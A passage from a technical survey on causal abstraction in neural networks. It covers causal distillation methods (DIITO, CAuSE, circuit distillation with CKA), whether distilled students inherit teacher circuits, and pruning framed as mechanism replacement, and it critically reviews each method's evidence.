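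Researchers can use an existing network as the target instead of writing a causal model themselves. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) did this in *CAuSE* to train a system that explains the decisions of an image-and-text classifier. The second network then learns the target's mistakes as well.

A more radical alternative uses no target. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) proposes self-interventional learning, in which a system disables its own components, records how much its output changes, and fits a model that predicts the effects of interventions it hasn't tried. The system isn't told what any component does. The main tests used an artificial network with 24 components whose roles Tomaszewski knew.

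Much of the interest lies in pairs. If C is the size of the change in the output, the interaction between components i and j is

J = C(i and j together) − C(i) − C(j)

Two interchangeable components have a large positive J, because disabling either one does little damage but disabling both does a lot. Complementary components, which work only as a pair, have a negative J, because once one is disabled, disabling the other does no further damage. The learner got the sign right for 58 of 60 interchangeable pairs (97%), but for only 18% of complementary ones. As the number of pairs it had tried rose from 4 to 56, its average prediction error on untried pairs fell from 0.034 to 0.015.

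It was less clear that this knowledge was useful. The system had to choose which of six pairs of components would do the least damage if disabled, on a scale where 0 is the best choice and 1 the worst. Random choices scored 0.38 and the learned model scored 0.26. Adding up the effects of the single components scored 0.29, which was not significantly worse than the learned model. In a separate test on an image classifier, using such predictions to choose repairs was no better than trying the repairs directly.

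In the main experiments, only a separate statistical model, a set of decision trees, is trained, while the network it describes stays fixed. The approach is therefore closer to automated analysis than to training, despite its name. The problem is also easier than IIT's. The learned model predicts how much the output will change if a component is disabled, but not what the component computes or what the network would answer if the component's value were different. Tomaszewski's method needs no causal model largely because it is not meant to identify the algorithm the network implements.

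## Training a student to respond to interventions as its teacher does

Causal abstraction is a relation between two models, and training can change either one. In interchange intervention training, Geiger and colleagues fixed the high-level causal model and trained the low-level network to match it. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) instead fixes the low-level model, a large trained network called the teacher, and trains the high-level model, a smaller network called the student. Its distillation interchange intervention training objective (DIITO) pushes the student's responses to swaps towards the teacher's.

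With DIITO, nobody has to write down an algorithm, because the teacher supplies the target output for every swap. But the student doesn't explain the teacher in any ordinary sense, because a 6-layer network that abstracts a 12-layer one is hardly easier to understand, even though it is smaller.

### What the extra loss can teach

Ordinary distillation can't distinguish two networks that add three numbers in a different order, because their outputs always agree. Suppose the teacher computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. The student has two hidden neurons and outputs their sum:

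h1 = a + w·b

h2 = (1 − w)·b + c

The output is a + b + c whatever the weight w is, so the student matches the teacher's output on every input, and ordinary distillation provides no training signal to change w.

We now align h1 with S and replace the value of each on the base input (1, 2, 3) with its value on the source input (4, 5, 6). The teacher outputs 9 + 3 = 12. In the student, h1 becomes 4 + 5w and h2 stays at 2(1 − w) + 3, so the output is 9 + 3w. This matches the teacher's output only if w is 1. If w is 0, the student adds the last two numbers first and outputs 9.

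In general, the gap between the two outputs is (1 − w) times the difference between b in the source and b in the base. Gradient descent on the squared gap therefore moves w towards 1, unless the two inputs have the same b. The student learns to compute a + b in its first neuron, even if we don't know that the teacher does this.

### The algorithm and its losses

Wu and colleagues used BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words, as the teacher. In their illustration, the base is "I ate some ___." and the source is "The water ___ solid." Each training step works as follows:

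1. Draw a base and a source at random from the training text.
2. Pick one student layer and 30% of the token positions, and look up which teacher layers correspond to that student layer.
3. Run the teacher on the source and store its activations at those layers and positions. Then run it on the base with the stored activations inserted, and keep its output probabilities as the target.
4. Do the same with the student, using its own activations.
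5. Compare the two outputs and adjust the student's weights.

In the illustration, the swap affects the second token, so the activations for "water" replace those for "ate". The teacher then predicts "pizza" and the student "salad", and the update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

loss = Σ CE(T(b, s), S(b, s))

where T(b, s) and S(b, s) are the output distributions of the teacher and the student on the base b after the swap from the source s. CE is the cross-entropy, with a temperature to smooth the distributions. Since the target is a distribution instead of a single right answer, the cross-entropy doesn't fall to zero when the student is perfect. It falls to the entropy of the teacher's own distribution, and reaches this minimum only when the two distributions are equal.

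DIITO adds this loss to three others, which come from DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT from 2019:

- *The masked-word loss* is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the word that was actually there.
- *The output loss* is the cross-entropy between the student's output distribution and the teacher's, on an ordinary run.
- *The cosine loss* depends on the angle between the two networks' last hidden states at the masked words. It is lowest when they point in the same direction.

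All the losses have equal weight. One variant adds a fifth, which applies the cosine loss to the last hidden states after a swap.

### Which layers and tokens to swap

The alignment says which parts of the teacher correspond to which parts of the student. Wu and colleagues kept token positions the same in both networks and tried three ways of pairing the layers:

- *Full.* Each student layer corresponds to a block of consecutive teacher layers. A 3-layer student has blocks of four layers, and a 6-layer student should have blocks of two. (The printed formula has a fixed 4 in it, so it works only for the 3-layer student.)
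- *Middle.* The student's middle layer corresponds to the teacher's middle layer, and the other layers have no counterpart.
- *Late.* The student's first two layers correspond to the teacher's layers 10 and 11.

In constructive abstraction terms, the full alignment merges each block of teacher layers into one high-level variable, while the middle alignment drops most of the teacher's variables. Swapping a whole block lets other tokens read the source's values earlier than swapping only its last layer does. If we overwrite a token's activations in layers 5 to 8, other tokens can read the source's values from layer 5 when computing their layer 6 activations, but if we overwrite only layer 8, they can't use them until layer 9.

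The late alignment is strange for a 6-layer student. After layer 11, the teacher has only one layer left in which tokens can exchange information, so swapping one token's activations there probably changes little except the prediction at that position. For a swap at the student's second layer to have the same effect, the student would have to do nearly all its computation in its first two layers and exchange little information between tokens in the other four.

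For the full alignment, Wu and colleagues also compared three ways to choose the tokens: a consecutive stretch (the default), random positions, and the masked words.

### The results

The teacher had 12 layers, and the students had 6 or 3 layers of the same width. Each student started with copies of some of the teacher's layers. Wu and colleagues distilled the students in three passes over WikiText, about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. They ran each distillation with three random seeds and fine-tuned each resulting student five times per task, for a total of 15 runs per task.

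They measured perplexity, the score on GLUE (a collection of language-understanding tasks) and the share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD (questions about a passage). A perplexity of 15 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely words, so lower is better. The table gives the results for the 6-layer students, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training | Perplexity | GLUE | SQuAD exact match |
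|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 15.69 (1.51) | 75.80 (0.42) | 70.23 (0.75) |
| DIITO, middle | 14.32 (0.12) | 76.71 (0.47) | 71.93 (0.31) |
| DIITO, late | 14.93 (0.23) | 76.80 (0.34) | 71.47 (0.28) |
| DIITO, full | 13.59 (0.25) | 76.67 (0.21) | 71.96 (0.29) |
| DIITO, full, random tokens | 13.95 (0.18) | 76.84 (0.29) | 71.90 (0.54) |
| DIITO, full, masked words | 13.99 (0.16) | 76.80 (0.32) | 71.77 (0.59) |
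| DIITO, full, extra cosine loss | 13.45 (0.19) | 77.14 (0.37) | 71.94 (0.31) |

Every variant beat ordinary distillation on every measure here. The best variants lowered perplexity from 15.69 to 13.45, and raised the GLUE score from 75.80 to 77.14 and the SQuAD score from 70.23 to 71.96. The paper reports the last two gains as relative improvements of "+1.77%" and "+2.46%", which are 1.34 and 1.73 points. The best variant differs by measure, and Wu and colleagues picked it on the same development sets they report, so the best figures are slightly optimistic.

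The perplexity gain for this student is less certain than it looks. The caption lists 15 runs for all tasks, but according to the appendix, the perplexities come from only three, since they don't involve fine-tuning. The three baseline runs also varied a lot. The gain is much clearer for the 3-layer student, whose perplexity fell from 29.51 to 24.85, with standard deviations of about 0.3 and 0.6.

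The paper's most striking result is almost certainly an error. It reports an exact-match score of 26.04 on SQuAD for the 3-layer baseline, compared with about 58.7 for the DIITO students. The baseline's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, is 68.38. That is 42 points above its exact match, while the gap for every other student is only 9 to 12 points. The entry "26.04 (0.93)" is also identical, including the standard deviation, to a perplexity in the next row. The preprint, *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021), reports the same F1 score for the baseline but an exact match of 56.50. The true gain is therefore probably about 2 points, not 32.

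The appendix shows that the gains were uneven across the GLUE tasks. With the full alignment, the 3-layer student's average rose by 1.94 points, but nearly two thirds of this came from the task of rating how similar two sentences are. The best 6-layer variant improved on all eight tasks, but 44% of its total gain came from judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

Wu and colleagues also point out that their student keeps 97% of the published DistilBERT's GLUE performance with 97% less training data. Little of this is due to DIITO, because the matched student without DIITO keeps 95%, and both students start from layers of a teacher that had already trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

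### Does the student become an abstraction of the teacher?

Wu and colleagues describe DIITO as pushing the student to become a causal abstraction of the teacher, but they didn't test whether the student becomes one. The paper and its appendix report only perplexities and task scores, not IIA or even the DIITO loss on pairs of inputs that the student hasn't seen.

The missing test would be easy to run. We could perform swaps on new text and count how often the student and the teacher then predict the same word, with an ordinary student as the baseline. As with IIA in general, we should score the swaps that change the teacher's prediction separately, because each swap leaves 70% of the positions at the chosen layer unchanged.

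The scores on GLUE and SQuAD are especially indirect evidence because the students were fine-tuned on each task before being tested. Fine-tuning changes the weights without rewarding a student for responding to swaps as its original teacher does, so even an exact match after distillation might be lost.

Each swap involves one student layer and one source, so training never combines interventions on different layers or takes activations from several sources at once. As with interchange intervention training, a student with a low training loss might therefore match the teacher on single swaps but fail to match it on joint ones.

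### Could extra training signal explain the gain?

The task scores would also improve if the fourth loss only acted as more training. Wu and colleagues write in the preprint that they compute the ordinary losses on only one of the two inputs, the source. The base therefore gives the DIITO student output distributions from the teacher that the baseline student doesn't receive in that step. Since the swap leaves most of the base's activations alone, some of the DIITO loss is probably ordinary distillation on a second example.

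Wu and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to keep the fourth loss but leave out the swap. They also don't report pairing the student's layers with the wrong teacher layers, although the late alignment comes close to this. For the 6-layer student, the late alignment had the worst perplexity of the three alignments, but all three scored within 0.13 points of each other on GLUE. Perhaps the student trained with the late alignment really did learn to do in two layers what the teacher does in its first 11. It seems more likely that much of the gain on GLUE doesn't depend on getting the alignment right.

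The choice of tokens hardly mattered. Consecutive tokens, random tokens and masked words gave perplexities between 13.59 and 13.99, and their GLUE scores differed by less than 0.2. This doesn't tell us much about the mechanism, because all three variants insert real activations from a source input at matching places in both networks. An abstraction ought to hold for any choice of tokens, but extra data would also help all three variants about equally.

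Perplexity is the best evidence that the alignment matters. It was lower with the full alignment than with the other two for both sizes of student, and for the 6-layer student the gap was larger than the variation between runs would suggest. But the full alignment also covers every layer, so its swaps are more varied, which might help even if the exact pairing of layers didn't matter.

A small experiment by Starshak, in *Few-Shot Causal Distillation*, a Stanford course project that DIITO's first author helped to mentor, comes closer to a control. Starshak trained 6-layer students to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using only 10% of the training data. One variant had no source input at all. It mixed the activations at the chosen positions with a random vector Y:

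new activation = λ · old activation + (1 − λ) · Y

The proportion λ was also random, and the student and teacher received the same λ and Y. The student still had to match the teacher's output after the disturbance.

| Training on 10% of the reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No DIITO | 86.81% |
| DIITO | 89.79% |
| Random vectors instead of a source | 89.22% |
| Source is the base with 30% of its tokens replaced at random | 90.60% |

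The random vectors, which are also interventions, achieved about four fifths of DIITO's gain. This suggests that the student benefits mostly from imitating the teacher while both models' hidden states are disturbed, and that the disturbed states needn't carry the meaning of another sentence. Abstraction in the usual sense concerns states that do carry such meaning.

The evidence is weak because Starshak made only a few runs, and the random-vector student had different settings for weight decay and dropout, two techniques that reduce overfitting. Results on other tasks were mixed. With 10% of the data, DIITO raised the score for judging grammaticality from 15.04 to 28.52, but lowered accuracy at recognising paraphrases from 72.00% to 71.01%. With all the film reviews, accuracy was 90.94% whether or not DIITO was used.

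### What followed

In February 2022, DIITO's first author released code for distilling teachers already fine-tuned on a particular task. Its description, *Causal Distill XXS* (2022), calls the work ongoing research and gives no results. There seems to be no published test of DIITO itself on a current large language model, so the evidence for it still comes from experiments with BERT.

The closest successor is CAuSE, which Bandyopadhyay and colleagues published in December 2025 to explain the decisions of image-and-text classifiers, such as one that judges whether a meme is offensive. The classifier's encoder turns the input into a hidden state, and a small network, C1, turns the hidden state into a decision. Both stay frozen. The hidden state also goes to GPT-2 small, which writes an explanation. Another component converts GPT-2's output scores back into a vector, from which a second small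 network, C2, predicts the classifier's decision.

Training combines four losses. The first trains GPT-2 to write explanations like those in the training data, and the second trains C2 to match C1's output. The third swaps a random 20% of the neurons in C1 and the same neurons in C2, and penalises any difference between the resulting outputs. The fourth pulls C2's weights towards C1's. As in DIITO, the trained network is supposed to become an abstraction of the frozen one.

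Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that it does if C2 becomes identical to C1. This is weaker than it sounds, because two networks with the same weights respond identically to swaps when given the same input. The result also covers the whole chain up to C2's decision, whereas users see only GPT-2's text. C2 reads the scores GPT-2 gives every word in its vocabulary, and these can carry information that never appears in the text.

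To test the explanations, they altered the hidden state until the classifier changed its decision, and checked whether the explainer's decision changed too. Their score combined this result with how often the explainer produced a usable answer. The full method scored best in 10 of the 12 pairings of four classifiers with three datasets. But the version they compared it with lacked both the swap loss and the weight loss, so we can't tell which one helped. All runs used the same random seed.

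In one example, the classifier answered yes when asked whether a storm was going on in a picture, and CAuSE generated the explanation "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues think this may reveal that the classifier relies on a superficial shortcut. That's plausible, but to confirm it they would need to change the picture's colours and see whether the answer changes.

### Other methods with the same name

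"Causal distillation" can also refer to methods that need no access to a network's internal states. *Causal Distillation* (Muhebwa and Osman, 2025) uses "causal" to describe the content of a text. GPT-4 wrote explanations of why evidence supports or contradicts claims about the climate, and three models with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters learned to write similar ones. Writing similar explanations doesn't show that the students reason like GPT-4, or that GPT-4's explanations describe how it reached its own conclusions.

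The paper measures success by finding, for each sentence in the student's explanation, the most similar one in GPT-4's, then doing the same in the other direction and averaging the similarities. The students scored between 0.86 and 0.91, but the paper gives no scores from before training. The measure also doesn't test whether an explanation is true. One common error was reversing cause and effect, such as claiming that warming raises CO₂ emissions, and a similarity measure may well not penalize this.

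A second group of methods does intervene, but on the input. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, look for words that distract the student. They take problems that only the teacher solves, and use gradients to find words that affect the student much more than the teacher. If deleting such words lets the student solve the problem, they train the student to match the teacher both on the full problem and on the shortened one:

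loss = λ · KL(full problem) + (1 − λ) · KL(shortened problem)

Each KL term compares the teacher's output distribution with the student's. With teachers of about 70 billion parameters and students of 1 to 3 billion, the better version of the method beat ordinary distillation by 1.7 to 2.9 points on mathematics and 2.1 to 2.6 on programming. Guo and colleagues also ran a kind of control that DIITO lacks, in which they deleted the same number of words at random. This lowered accuracy on two of three mathematics benchmarks, so extra examples alone don't explain the gain.

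*MCD* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about images after seeing a few worked examples. The method uses the teacher's gradients to select the pieces of text and image that support its answer. It then checks that the teacher's output stays about the same when everything else is replaced, and changes when the selected pieces are replaced. The student learns to reproduce both results. When the selected pieces are replaced, the loss compares the changes in the two models' outputs instead of the outputs themselves. For example, if the teacher's probability for an answer falls from 0.9 to 0.4, a student whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3 matches it.

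The method was 3.5 to 6.1 points better than ordinary distillation for three families of models, including Qwen3.5. Choosing the evidence at random gave about a quarter of the gain on a subset of the tests. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Li and colleagues also measured how closely the student's responses matched the teacher's on new prompts. The correlation between the effects of removing evidence on the student and on the teacher was 0.45 after ordinary distillation and 0.68 with their method.

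This is good evidence that a student can learn which parts of an input its teacher relies on, but it doesn't show that the two networks process those parts in the same way. As with the two adding networks, researchers would have to test that by intervening on internal values, which DIITO does.

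## Whether a student inherits its teacher's mechanisms

DIITO trains a student to respond as its teacher does when internal activations are swapped, but most students learn only from their teacher's outputs. They might still learn the teacher's mechanisms, since one way to reproduce a network's answers is to compute them in the same way. Several studies have looked for signs of the teacher's mechanisms in distilled networks.

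### What outputs alone pass on

A distilled student doesn't always even behave much like its teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 networks, most of them in a setting where the student has the same architecture and starting weights as the teacher, which should make copying easy. They compared the students with two kinds of control, one trained without a teacher on the same data in a different order, and the other trained with a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability.

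The fake teacher often produced the largest gains in accuracy. Real students sometimes agreed with their teachers more than the controls did, but usually not by much. Where the extra agreement was substantial, it was greater on inputs the teacher got wrong. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, because an independent network already agrees with the teacher on most of the inputs the teacher gets right.

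In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues studied which input features a network relies on. They trained image classifiers on pictures that combined a photograph, an item of clothing and a small box of random pixels. Any of the three could reveal the class, the box by its position. When the box was informative in both the teacher's data and the student's, both networks used it and ignored the photograph and the clothing. A student could also learn to use the clothing when its teacher never had. The teacher used the box to label the pictures correctly, and the student learned that the clothing predicted those labels.

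In language models, we can ask which combinations of words matter. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of "green hand", which can mean a beginner. If v is the model's score for the right answer, the interaction between the two words is

v(both words) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither)

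They computed such interactions for every combination of words in an instruction and compared the strongest 10% in teacher and student. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%. For the smallest GPT-2 student, the overlap rose from 20% before distillation to 23–27% afterwards, depending on the method. The students became more like their teachers, but the highest overlap for any of the three in the main comparison was 32%.

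All three studies compare only the networks' behavior, so none of their tests could distinguish the two networks that add three numbers in different orders.

### GPT-2 and its student

*Distilled Circuits*, by Reilly Haskins and Benjamin Adams, compares the circuits inside teachers and their students. The main pair was GPT-2 small, a teacher with 12 layers, and its student DistilGPT-2, which has 6. The task was to continue a sequence of numbers placed among other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Haskins and Adams measured the gap between the logit of the correct next number and that of the last number in the prompt. They replaced each attention head and MLP in turn with its average on scrambled sequences, and kept it in the circuit if this reduced the gap by at least 20%. With everything outside its circuit ablated, each network retained about 80% of the gap.

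They then matched attention heads by inspecting which tokens each head attends to, and MLPs by comparing the main directions in which their activations vary. The table shows the most important heads, numbered from 0, and how much of the logit gap disappears when each is ablated.

| Role | GPT-2 | Loss | DistilGPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to earlier similar tokens | layer 1, head 5 | 28% | none | – |
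| Detects the numbers | layer 4, head 4 | 33% | layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
| Moves them to the last token | layer 7, head 11 | 42% | layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Attends to the last number, to find its successor | layer 9, head 1 | 35% | layer 4, head 1 | 78% |

The student kept three of the four roles. It also seemed to merge the teacher's layer 9 and 10 MLPs, which compute the next number, into its own layer 4 MLP. It had no counterpart to the teacher's layer 8 MLP, which does more harm than good because it pushes the answer towards repeating the last number.

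The student probably had these heads before distillation began, so they are not strong evidence that distillation transfers mechanisms. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) point out in *What Survives Distillation?* that DistilGPT-2 started with copies of every other layer of GPT-2. Each surviving head has the same number within its layer in both networks. With 12 heads per layer, three such matches would happen by chance about once in 1,700 times. The missing heads also fit this explanation if the copied layers included 4, 7 and 9 but not 1, 8 and 10. Distillation would then have preserved the heads, which is easier than teaching them to a student that starts from scratch.

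Haskins and Adams found that the student depends more heavily on each component than the teacher does. Averaged over components, ablation did about four times as much damage in DistilGPT-2 as in GPT-2. The ratio was about 2.7 for BERT and DistilBERT, and 2.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron, a 4-billion-parameter student made by removing layers from Llama and then distilling. They conclude that students are less robust because they lack backup components. The students are less robust to ablation, but these experiments didn't test whether they also fail more often on unfamiliar inputs.

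Some circuits don't survive in the student at all. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the same pair on two tasks with well-studied circuits. In the first, the model must complete a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. GPT-2 does this 94.0% of the time and DistilGPT-2 87.3%. Head 1 of the student's layer 4 again resembles head 1 of the teacher's layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945 between their attention patterns. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this "active remapping", but we would again expect this from a copied head.

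On the second task, indirect object identification, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 35.2%. That is worse than guessing between the two names, perhaps because the student tends to choose the name that appears more often. In GPT-2, heads called name movers attend to the right name and raise its probability. Some student heads had attention patterns that correlated with those of name movers at up to 0.78, but no matched head raised the right name's probability as a name mover does.

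Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that circuits survive if their critical computations fit into the student's depth. This is hard to test with only two circuits, and the late heads of both lie in layers that a 6-layer student doesn't have. If the student received a copy of layer 9, it started with copies of two name mover heads, so copying a head isn't enough to preserve what it does.

To avoid matching heads by hand, Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score. They match each teacher component to the student component with the most similar activations, and average the following quantity over all pairs:

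S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

S is the similarity of the activations. I_T and I_S measure how much ablating each component of the teacher and student hurts performance on the task, scaled so that the most important component in each network gets 1. GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT-2 score 0.95 on number sequences, but they also score 0.92 on indirect object identification, which DistilGPT-2 can't do. This is probably because most components matter little in both networks, and each pair of such components adds nearly its full similarity to the average. A high score therefore doesn't show that the student has inherited the teacher's circuit for the task.

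### When two networks have the same interpretation

A more principled comparison needs a definition of when two networks work in the same way. Interpreting each network once and comparing the results isn't enough, because a single network can have several valid interpretations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For approximate equivalence, it measures how far an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other.

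Nobody can list all the implementations, so their test samples some. Given networks A and B, each round works as follows:

1. Make two variants of A by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. Do the same for B.
2. Check whether the first variant of A is at least as close to the other variant of A as to a variant of B. If so, add 1 to a running total s.
3. Do the same with A and B exchanged.

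The distance between two networks depends on how well a linear function of one network's hidden states predicts the other's, in both directions. After n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If A and B have different interpretations, each variant should always be closer to its own sibling, so s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If they have the same interpretation, the sibling should be closer only about half the time, so s/n is about 1 and the score is close to 1.

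Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs, four that sort and two that count, to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They trained 100 transformers to implement each program. Pairs of transformers with the same program had high scores. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs with a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01. The score can therefore distinguish broad strategies as well as exact programs.

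They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, a task for which earlier research had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. The Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so researchers might be able to interpret a small model and apply the result to a large one, which would be just as useful for a student and its teacher.

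The test has two main limitations. Someone must first find each network's circuit to know which parts can safely vary. The test also compares hidden states, not the effects of changing them. Sun and Toneva prove that networks with similar hidden states have nearly equivalent interpretations, but their bound on how far the interpretations are from equivalent also grows with how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ. If an interpretation is so general that very different networks implement it, similar hidden states guarantee little about whether the networks' interpretations are equivalent.

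### Circuit distillation

Somin Wadhwa, Silvio Amir and Byron Wallace tried to transfer a circuit deliberately with their method, *Circuit Distillation*. It requires access to the teacher's activations, a known circuit for the skill, and a student that already has a weak version of the skill, since otherwise the student has no heads to match with the teacher's. They still recommend ordinary distillation for producing a small model that is good at many things.

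The first step is to pair the heads in the two circuits. The researchers ablate each head by replacing its activations with their mean, and measure accuracy on the task, written P here:

student effect = P(student) − P(student without head s)

teacher effect = P(student) − P(teacher without head t)

Wadhwa and colleagues pair each student head with the teacher head whose effect is closest, and acknowledge that this pairing is a heuristic. The second formula subtracts from the student's normal accuracy, not the teacher's, so P(student) cancels when we compare the two effects. The method therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves both networks with the same accuracy. Suppose the student's accuracy is 0.72 and the teacher's is 0.85. If removing a student head leaves 0.60, its ideal partner is a teacher head whose removal also leaves 0.60, even though the student loses 0.12 and the teacher loses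 0.25. Even equal losses wouldn't show that two heads do the same job, since a head that finds the right box and a head that fetches its contents could be equally important.

The second step is to make the paired heads more similar. Their activations can't be compared number by number, because the two heads may have different sizes and arrange the same information differently. The method instead uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar each head makes different inputs look. For m inputs, let X contain the student head's activations, with one row per input, and let Y contain the teacher head's. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ contain the dot product of every pair of rows. Then

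HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (m − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

H is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first formula, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is large when inputs that produce similar activations in one head also do so in the other. The second formula rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. Rotating a head's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them in only one direction generally changes it.

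The training loss combines this with ordinary distillation:

loss = CE(teacher's answer, student) + λ · Σ (1 − CKA)

The sum is over the paired heads, and λ is 0.5. Training updates only the student's circuit heads, which make up 11–15% of its attention heads.

### Results with controls

The teacher was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 billion and 3 billion. In the entity-tracking task, a model reads which object is in which box and must then say what a particular box contains. The theory-of-mind task asks what a character believes, for example after someone moves a book while its owner is out of the room. The table gives the 3-billion-parameter student's accuracy, with the isolated circuit's accuracy in brackets.

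| Training | Entity tracking | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 (0.70) | 0.58 (0.56) |
| All weights, teacher's answers | 0.78 (0.71) | 0.63 (0.56) |
| All weights, teacher's probabilities | 0.78 (0.71) | 0.63 (0.58) |
| Circuit heads, teacher's answers | 0.77 (0.75) | 0.62 (0.57) |
| The same, plus CKA for random pairs | 0.63 (0.61) | 0.49 (0.41) |
| The same, plus CKA for whole layers | 0.79 (0.78) | 0.63 (0.60) |
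| The same, plus CKA for matched heads | 0.82 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.65) |
| Teacher | 0.85 (0.81) | 0.76 (0.76) |

On entity tracking, distillation with matched heads closed 10 points of the 13-point gap between the untrained student and the teacher, while ordinary distillation closed 6. The gain was smaller on theory of mind, where the best student was still 11 points behind its teacher.

Random pairing shows that the choice of heads matters, but it is an easy control to beat because it left the student worse than no training at all. The whole-layer baseline, which needs no matching of heads, is harder to beat. It uses CKA to compare the full attention output of each student layer containing a circuit head with that of the teacher layer at about the same relative depth. Matched heads beat this baseline by 3 points on entity tracking, which is statistically significant, and by 2 on theory of mind,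 which isn't. For the 1-billion-parameter student, the gains were 3 and 5 points, both significant.

### Similar activations are not equal effects

Two heads can have a high CKA without having the same effect on the output. The student's later layers may ignore what the matched head contains, a problem shared by other losses that match hidden states. CKA can then be 1, and this part of the loss zero, even though swapping the head's activations changes the teacher's answer but not the student's.

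CKA can also be low when two heads have the same causal role. Suppose the matched heads both have the activation u, and both networks use it in the same way. The teacher's head also has a second activation, 3v, which the rest of the network doesn't use. If u and v are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, CKA between the two heads is 1/√82, or about 0.11, although swapping their activations has the same effect in both networks. The loss would push the student to encode v, even though the teacher doesn't use it.

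Grant (2025) gives a more realistic example in *Model Alignment Search*, a method that performs interchange interventions between networks. It learns a rotation for each network, copies some of the rotated coordinates from one network into the other, and tests whether the second network then behaves as it should given the copied values. Training also includes interventions within each network, so that the chosen coordinates carry information the network uses. Grant compared a recurrent network and a transformer that had both learned to count symbols and reproduce the count. Their hidden states looked fairly similar under CKA, but interventions between them mostly failed. The recurrent network stores the count in its hidden state, while the transformer recomputes it at every step.

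CKA also can't show whether a proposed translation between two networks is right, because it never uses the translation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested correct and deliberately wrong linear translations between the hidden states of Pythia models. A test that required either high CKA or accurate reconstruction accepted 12 of 20 wrong translations. The researchers then changed the hidden state of one model, translated the change into the other and compared the effects on the outputs. This test rejected all 20 wrong translations and accepted the right one in all four settings.

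The CKA objective therefore can't establish by itself that the student is a causal abstraction of the teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues recognise that higher accuracy doesn't prove that a mechanism transferred, and they ran three further checks on the smaller student, using new entity-tracking prompts:

| Measure | Before training | Teacher's answers only | With matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA of matched heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
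| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation of the heads' importance with the teacher's | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA confirms that training had the effect the loss was designed to produce, and that this effect carries over to new prompts. CKA with unmatched teacher heads stayed at 0.30–0.35, so the heads didn't become more alike in general. The attention result is more independent evidence, but it covers only the three pairs whose teacher heads matter most for fetching the answer.

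The last row is the best evidence, because it comes from an intervention. The researchers replaced each head's contribution to the output with its value on a scrambled prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They ranked the 34 matched pairs by this effect in each network and compared the rankings. The correlation of 0.55 is moderate, but it is twice the correlation after training on the teacher's answers alone. Before training it was 0.18, which suggests that the original pairing was rough.

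Even this measures only how important each head is. Two equally important heads could carry different information, with one carrying the position of the box and the other the name of the object. To rule this out, we could copy the matched heads' activations from a prompt where the box contains a phone into one where it contains keys, and see whether the teacher and student change their answers in the same way.

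## Making a network smaller by replacing its mechanisms

A student and its teacher are separate networks, so researchers have to work out which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. Pruning avoids this problem by removing parts of a trained network, so every part of the smaller network was already in the larger one. *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification* (Asiaee, 2026) uses this to turn pruning into a search for causal abstractions.

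Pruning dates from the 1980s and usually involves training a network, removing the parts that seem unimportant and retraining the rest. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights, while structured pruning deletes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. As Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) explain in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, unstructured pruning tends to preserve accuracy better, but structured pruning makes networks faster, because current hardware gains little from scattered zeros in a matrix.

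### Replacing a unit

Asiaee's method, causal mechanism reduction, is a kind of structured pruning. It keeps the mechanisms of some hidden units (neurons) in a layer and replaces each of the others with a constant or a linear function of the units it keeps. Both replacements are interventions on the original network. The resulting smaller network is also an explicit high-level causal model.

Suppose two hidden units, H1 and H2, feed into a neuron in the next layer that computes

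Z = 2·H1 + 3·H2 + 1

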